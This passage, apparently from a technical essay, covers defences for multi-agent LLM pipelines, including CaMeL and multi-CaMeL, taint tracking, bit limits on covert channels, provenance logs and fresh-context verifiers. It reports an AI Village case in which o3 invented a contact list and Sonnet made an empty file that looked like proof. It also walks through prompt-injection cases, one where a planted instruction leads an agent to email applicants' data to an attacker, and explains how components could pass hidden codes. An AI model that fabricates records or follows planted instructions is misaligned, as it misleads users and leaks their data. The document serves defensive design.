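Google DeepMind's CaMeL, also from 2025, separates planning from data more strictly. A planning model receives the user's request and the tool descriptions, then writes a short program for the whole task. A second model handles the untrusted data. A custom interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from and checks policies before each tool call. The data can determine which branch of the program runs, but it can't add new steps.

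The strength of this guarantee depends on the program. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes a test in which the user told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planner wrote a loop with a branch for every tool, so whoever wrote the file could choose almost any action even though the plan never changed. Turning on CaMeL's policy checks blocked every attack in these tests, but the agent completed far fewer tasks.

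Other tests also found large drawbacks. When *SecureClaw* (2026) ran CaMeL on AgentDojo, none of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. SecureClaw itself completed 59 and let few attacks succeed. CaMeL struggles partly because its planner has to write code for reading a tool's output before it has seen any. For agents that operate a computer's screen, *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports that a CaMeL-style design used 1.88 times as many tokens as an undefended agent. A Fides-style design used 29.6 times as many, because it called the planner again at every step with the full history.

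### When two CaMeL agents work together

A pipeline of CaMeL agents doesn't automatically inherit the guarantee that each agent has on its own. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) showed this with an orchestrator, a database agent and a notification agent. The user asked the agents to send a summary of job applicants to Julie on Slack, and an attacker had planted an instruction in the database.

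The database agent and the orchestrator both treated the planted text as data, so their plans didn't change. But the orchestrator put the summary into its message to the notification agent, which treats every message from the orchestrator as a trusted request. Although all three agents followed their own rules, the notification agent's planner read the planted instruction and added a step that emailed the applicants' details to the attacker.

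Peters-Gill and colleagues proved that if a system has at least two agents and one source of untrusted data, and the agents can use one tool's result in a request to another, some request will let untrusted data change the system's plan. Their solution, multi-CaMeL, splits each message between agents into an instruction and a set of data values. The receiving planner gets only the instruction, and the software rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output.

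The evaluation of multi-CaMeL ran 949 attacks on each of five models. On average, 12.9% succeeded against undefended agents, 0.2% against agents that each had their own CaMeL, and none against multi-CaMeL. Two older models account for nearly all of the 12.9%, and GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without any defence, so these attacks are probably too easy to test the strongest models. On a benchmark of industrial tasks, giving each agent its own CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 points on average and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Using multi-CaMeL to protect the handoffs between agents lowered it by only another 3.2 points on average and 0.85 points for the two strongest.

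In the placebo pipeline, multi-CaMeL would send the classifier a fixed instruction and pass the list of trial arms as data. A sentence planted in the paper couldn't give the classifier a new task, but it could still lead the model reading the list to answer "placebo", because the task requires that model to read the text.

### What labels miss inside a model

Fides gives a model's output the combined label of everything in its context, because nobody can trace precisely which parts the model used. This is safe for blocking actions, but it isn't much help for tracing a failure. If a component has read 40 messages, one of them untrusted, the label shows that its answer may depend on untrusted text, but not whether that message affected the answer.

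Costa and colleagues mention one refinement, which is to find the messages that seem to matter and generate the answer again from those alone. The narrower label is then correct, because the model generated the new answer without the others.

Cai, Wen and Tang (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, trace influences after a run has finished. Their system, NeuroTaint, looks for three things that ordinary tracking can miss:

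- text that a model has paraphrased
- text that changed which action an agent chose without appearing in that action
- text that an agent stored in memory and used in a later session

For the second kind, NeuroTaint replaces the suspect text with something neutral and tests whether the agent would still have taken the action, much like the paired-run test for a forbidden influence. On 400 scenarios that Cai and colleagues wrote, it scored 0.928 on a measure that combines missed influences and false alarms, compared with 0.522 for a baseline modelled on Fides. The comparison somewhat favours NeuroTaint because the scenarios cover the kinds of influence it was designed to find. NeuroTaint doesn't look for hidden codes.

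In *SafeFlow* (2026), a model does part of the labelling, so the same events can get different labels in different runs, even though fixed rules determine everything after that. An auditor of such a system therefore needs the labels from the original run, not regenerated ones.

Labels also don't cover what a model learned in training, so they can't reveal that two components misread "control capsule" in the same way.

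### Three bits per message

A developer can limit what a message carries without understanding anything about the model that wrote it. If a component must choose one of eight values, each message carries at most

$$\log_2 8 = 3 \text{ bits},$$

and $k$ messages carry at most $3k$ bits. Identifying one of 1,000 equally likely institutions with certainty takes at least four such messages. After a single message, the receiver could guess the institution correctly at most 8 times in 1,000, because eight possible messages can lead to at most eight different guesses. By comparison, 12 words chosen freely from a vocabulary of 10,000 could carry up to 159 bits, although sensible descriptions would carry much less.

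This bound holds for any code, including codes no detector could find. With rewriting, by contrast, someone has to measure how much hidden information it removes from a message. The bound also makes the receiver easier to test, because a developer can try all eight inputs.

The calculation has to include everything the sender controls. A list of four arms can appear in 24 orders, so the order can convey up to 4.6 more bits unless a program sorts the list. If the component can also stay silent, it has nine options instead of eight. The timing of messages and the number of retries can also convey information. Even one free-text "notes" field makes the bound almost meaningless.

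Fides can apply this idea by labeling a yes-or-no answer from untrusted text with its type. A policy may then allow the answer to influence an action because it carries only one bit. Costa and colleagues left this feature out of their tests because few AgentDojo tasks needed it, so the zero successful attacks in those tests aren't evidence that it works. One bit can still do harm, for example when it determines whether a payment goes out.

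The main drawback is lost detail. An extractor limited to eight values can't report that a capsule looked identical but contained an older drug. Including "unclear" among the values helps, as long as someone reads the papers marked "unclear".

### A contact list that never existed

Many shared stores need free text, so a developer can't restrict every entry to eight values. The next best option is to record where each entry came from. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes what can happen without such a record. In 2025, agents from several companies were organising an event in the AI Village, a public experiment run by AI Digest. OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people. When it asked Claude Sonnet to look up the list, Sonnet created an empty file with a plausible name. The other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for the list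 for four days, although people repeatedly told them it wasn't real.

A record of who created the file, and on what evidence, would have made the mistake much easier to find. DeLM, the system with no main agent, requires some of this information in its shared log. Mao and colleagues explain that an agent posting a finding must state its evidence and when the finding applies. If another agent finds a defect, it posts a failure report, which stays open until someone deals with it.

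*AgentKernel* (2026) proposes stricter rules for shared memory. Memories are private unless someone authorises sharing them, each entry links back to its origin, and the system records which agents access it. An auditor can therefore see which agents read an entry, which many logs don't record, but not whether they used it or whether the entry is true.

### A verifier with a fresh context

A checker that has followed the whole conversation may adopt the worker's mistakes. *Goal-Aware Dynamic Multi-Agent Collaboration for Long-Horizon Tasks* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, GAD, that uses a fresh context for every check. GAD starts with one agent and adds others only when an agent asks to split its task. Each new task has a goal, conditions for accepting the result and a list of the earlier results it needs.

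When an agent says it has finished, a program runs any tests that apply. If they pass, a verifier starts with an empty context, reads the recorded evidence, and must address every acceptance condition, citing support for each. Other tasks can use the result only after the verifier accepts it. If the verifier rejects the work, the agent gets the reasons and tries again.

GAD also controls what each agent reads. A program gives the agent the original request, its own task, its recent work and the verified results that its task depends on. An auditor can therefore work out what the agent read and check whether a step was right given that input. However, GAD can also add related results from a shared collection, and the agent can search for more, so the declared dependencies aren't the complete input.

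Shen and colleagues' study of six ordinary multi-agent designs gave good reasons not to rely on separate contexts alone. Agents in these designs went off track two to five times as often as a single agent, mostly by repeating things that had already been tried. Between 4% and 30% of messages were irrelevant to the agent that received them.

With Claude Sonnet 4.6, GAD solved 71.9% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1, compared with 65.2% for the best other multi-agent system and 57.3% for the best single agent. On 51 hard software tasks, it was only two points ahead of the best single agent. On terminal tasks that both GAD and the comparison system solved, GAD typically used about 50,000 tokens, while most other multi-agent systems used 105,000 to 170,000. GAD used fewer tokens partly because it rarely used more than one agent. In a detailed study of 45 terminal tasks, it split only seven.

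These results don't show how well the verifier finds errors. Shen and colleagues tested GAD without goal tracking and without collaboration, but those tests don't isolate the verifier's contribution. An empty context removes the influence of the earlier conversation, but the verifier uses the same model as the workers, so it tends to share their mistakes. Every agent also sees the original request, so a wrong answer suggested by the user could influence all of them. Isolation reduced this risk in the 2023 question-decomposition experiment.

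### Limiting what each component may change

A verifier can approve a step that later becomes wrong because another component changes something the step relied on. A runtime contract states what each component may change, and ordinary software enforces it during the run. Such contracts are a practical version of rely and guarantee conditions.

DeLM and GAD already include rules of this kind. In DeLM, the first agent to claim a task gets it exclusively, and the command for importing shared files won't overwrite local changes it can't account for. In GAD, an agent can propose new tasks, but a program approves them only if the proposal cites at least one step the agent performed, stays within the budget and doesn't make any task depend on itself. The original goals stay fixed, so an agent can't make its work easier by rewriting the conditions for success.

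In the earlier example, the extractor changed its list after the classifier had read it. A useful contract would require the classifier to record which version it read. When the extractor published a new version, the software would mark the old classification as out of date and run the classifier again. This would prevent the pipeline from combining a new list with an old classification.

It could use a lot of compute in a system like DeLM, where agents often revise shared files, because each new version could trigger more reruns. The contract also covers only what its rules specify, which usually doesn't include whether an entry is true.

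### The placebo pipeline with these protections

A developer could combine these designs in the placebo pipeline as follows. This is a sketch rather than a tested system.

1. A program removes the authors' names and institutions from the paper and numbers the sentences.
2. The extractor gives the number of one sentence that describes each trial arm. A program sorts the numbers and copies the sentences into an append-only log.
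3. The classifier starts with an empty context and reads only those sentences. For each arm, it chooses "placebo", "active treatment", "no treatment" or "unclear".
4. A verifier built on a different model reads the question, the edited paper and the classifications, and cites a sentence in support of each verdict.
5. A program works out the answer from the classifications. Each component can add only its own entries to the log, and a new version of any entry triggers a rerun of the steps that used the old one.

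| Failure | Effect of the design | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The extractor passes on its guess in a comment or in the order of the arms | Prevents it | The extractor can't add comments, and a program sorts the arms |
| The extractor changes its list after the classifier has read it | Catches it | The classification records the old version |
| Someone has planted instructions in the paper | Reduces the harm | The instructions can't change the plan, but they can mislead a model that reads them |
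| The authors' institution affects the answer | Makes it less likely | The names are gone, but other details may identify the hospital |
| The answer describes the wrong trial | May catch it | The verifier can compare the answer with the original question |
| Every model takes "control capsule" to mean a placebo | Misses it | A different model may make the same mistake |
| The server keeps text from an abandoned request | Misses it | The leftover text never passes through the log |

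The extractor can still pass on more information through its choice of sentences than through any other channel. In a paper with 300 sentences, each sentence number can carry up to 8.2 bits, so the numbers for two arms could identify one institution among 1,000. Removing the institution before the extractor reads the paper therefore helps. The developer could then run the pipeline on pairs of papers that differ only in the remaining clues, such as the name of a city.

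The restrictions could also make the classifier less accurate. In the earlier example, removing the extractor's stray comments would lower the classifier's undetected error rate from 4.4% to 2%. But if losing useful context adds more than 2.4 points to its error rate, the restricted pipeline will make more undetected errors at that step than the original. The developer would need to measure this effect on real papers.

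### What the Australian report asks for

Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources published *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* in August 2026. The research organisation Gradient Institute wrote it as guidance, and it doesn't recommend particular policies. Many of its suggestions match the designs above.

The report describes structured handoffs as one of the most useful protections. In its example, a chatbot asks a booking agent to arrange a contractor's trip to Sydney. If the request is plain text, the booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive leaving from head office and books a business-class flight from the wrong airport. If the request is a form, the airport and cabin-class fields are empty, so the agent stops and asks. The form makes the missing information obvious without making either agent more capable.

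For shared work, the report asks organisations to:

- mark which files agents generated and which someone has verified
- record each agent's actions, messages, intermediate results and relevant context
- record what an agent inferred from a message as well as the message itself
- check the final result against the user's original task

It also covers permissions. An agent that delegates work should pass on only the permissions the task needs, and software should check authorisation again before each sensitive action. A request from another agent doesn't count as proof that a person approved it.

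The report recommends testing the whole system, including its human reviewers. Organisations should deliberately corrupt some messages and see whether the system recovers. They should also plant known errors in the work reviewers see and measure how many they catch. This second test is particularly valuable because a complete log is of little use if reviewers are too busy to notice anything in it.

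These requests are sensible, but the report gives few figures for how much each control reduces failures. They are also easiest to follow when one organisation runs all the agents. When other companies' agents are involved, there may be nobody who can see the full record or enforce one set of permissions.

### Do the restrictions defeat the purpose?

The evidence partly supports the objection that these designs take away much of the information sharing that people connect agents for. CaMeL completed less than a third of ordinary tasks in one test. In DeLM, removing any one of the agents' coordination methods made two agents about as slow as one.

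Sharing can improve checking as well as speed. When a DeLM agent finds a defect in a shared result, every other agent receives its failure report and must address any reports that affect its solution before submitting. If the agents had worked separately, one might have found the defect while the others submitted it. DeLM's accuracy on long coding tasks was up to 17.5 points above the best alternative. That gain also includes the benefit of reusing work, so it doesn't show how many errors the agents caught for each other.

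The AI Village agents could also see each other's work, which spread the mistake instead of correcting it. Seeing each other's work seems most likely to help when an entry includes evidence that another agent can test. For example, agents can easily check a failed test if the entry includes the command that produced it. An empty file with a convincing name contains nothing to check, but they may take its existence as evidence.

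The timing of sharing also matters. The Australian report suggests hiding other agents' answers until each agent has given its own. In the placebo pipeline, two classifiers could record their verdicts separately, then exchange the sentences they relied on and change their answers if necessary. They could still correct each other, and an auditor could see what each concluded before the other could influence it.
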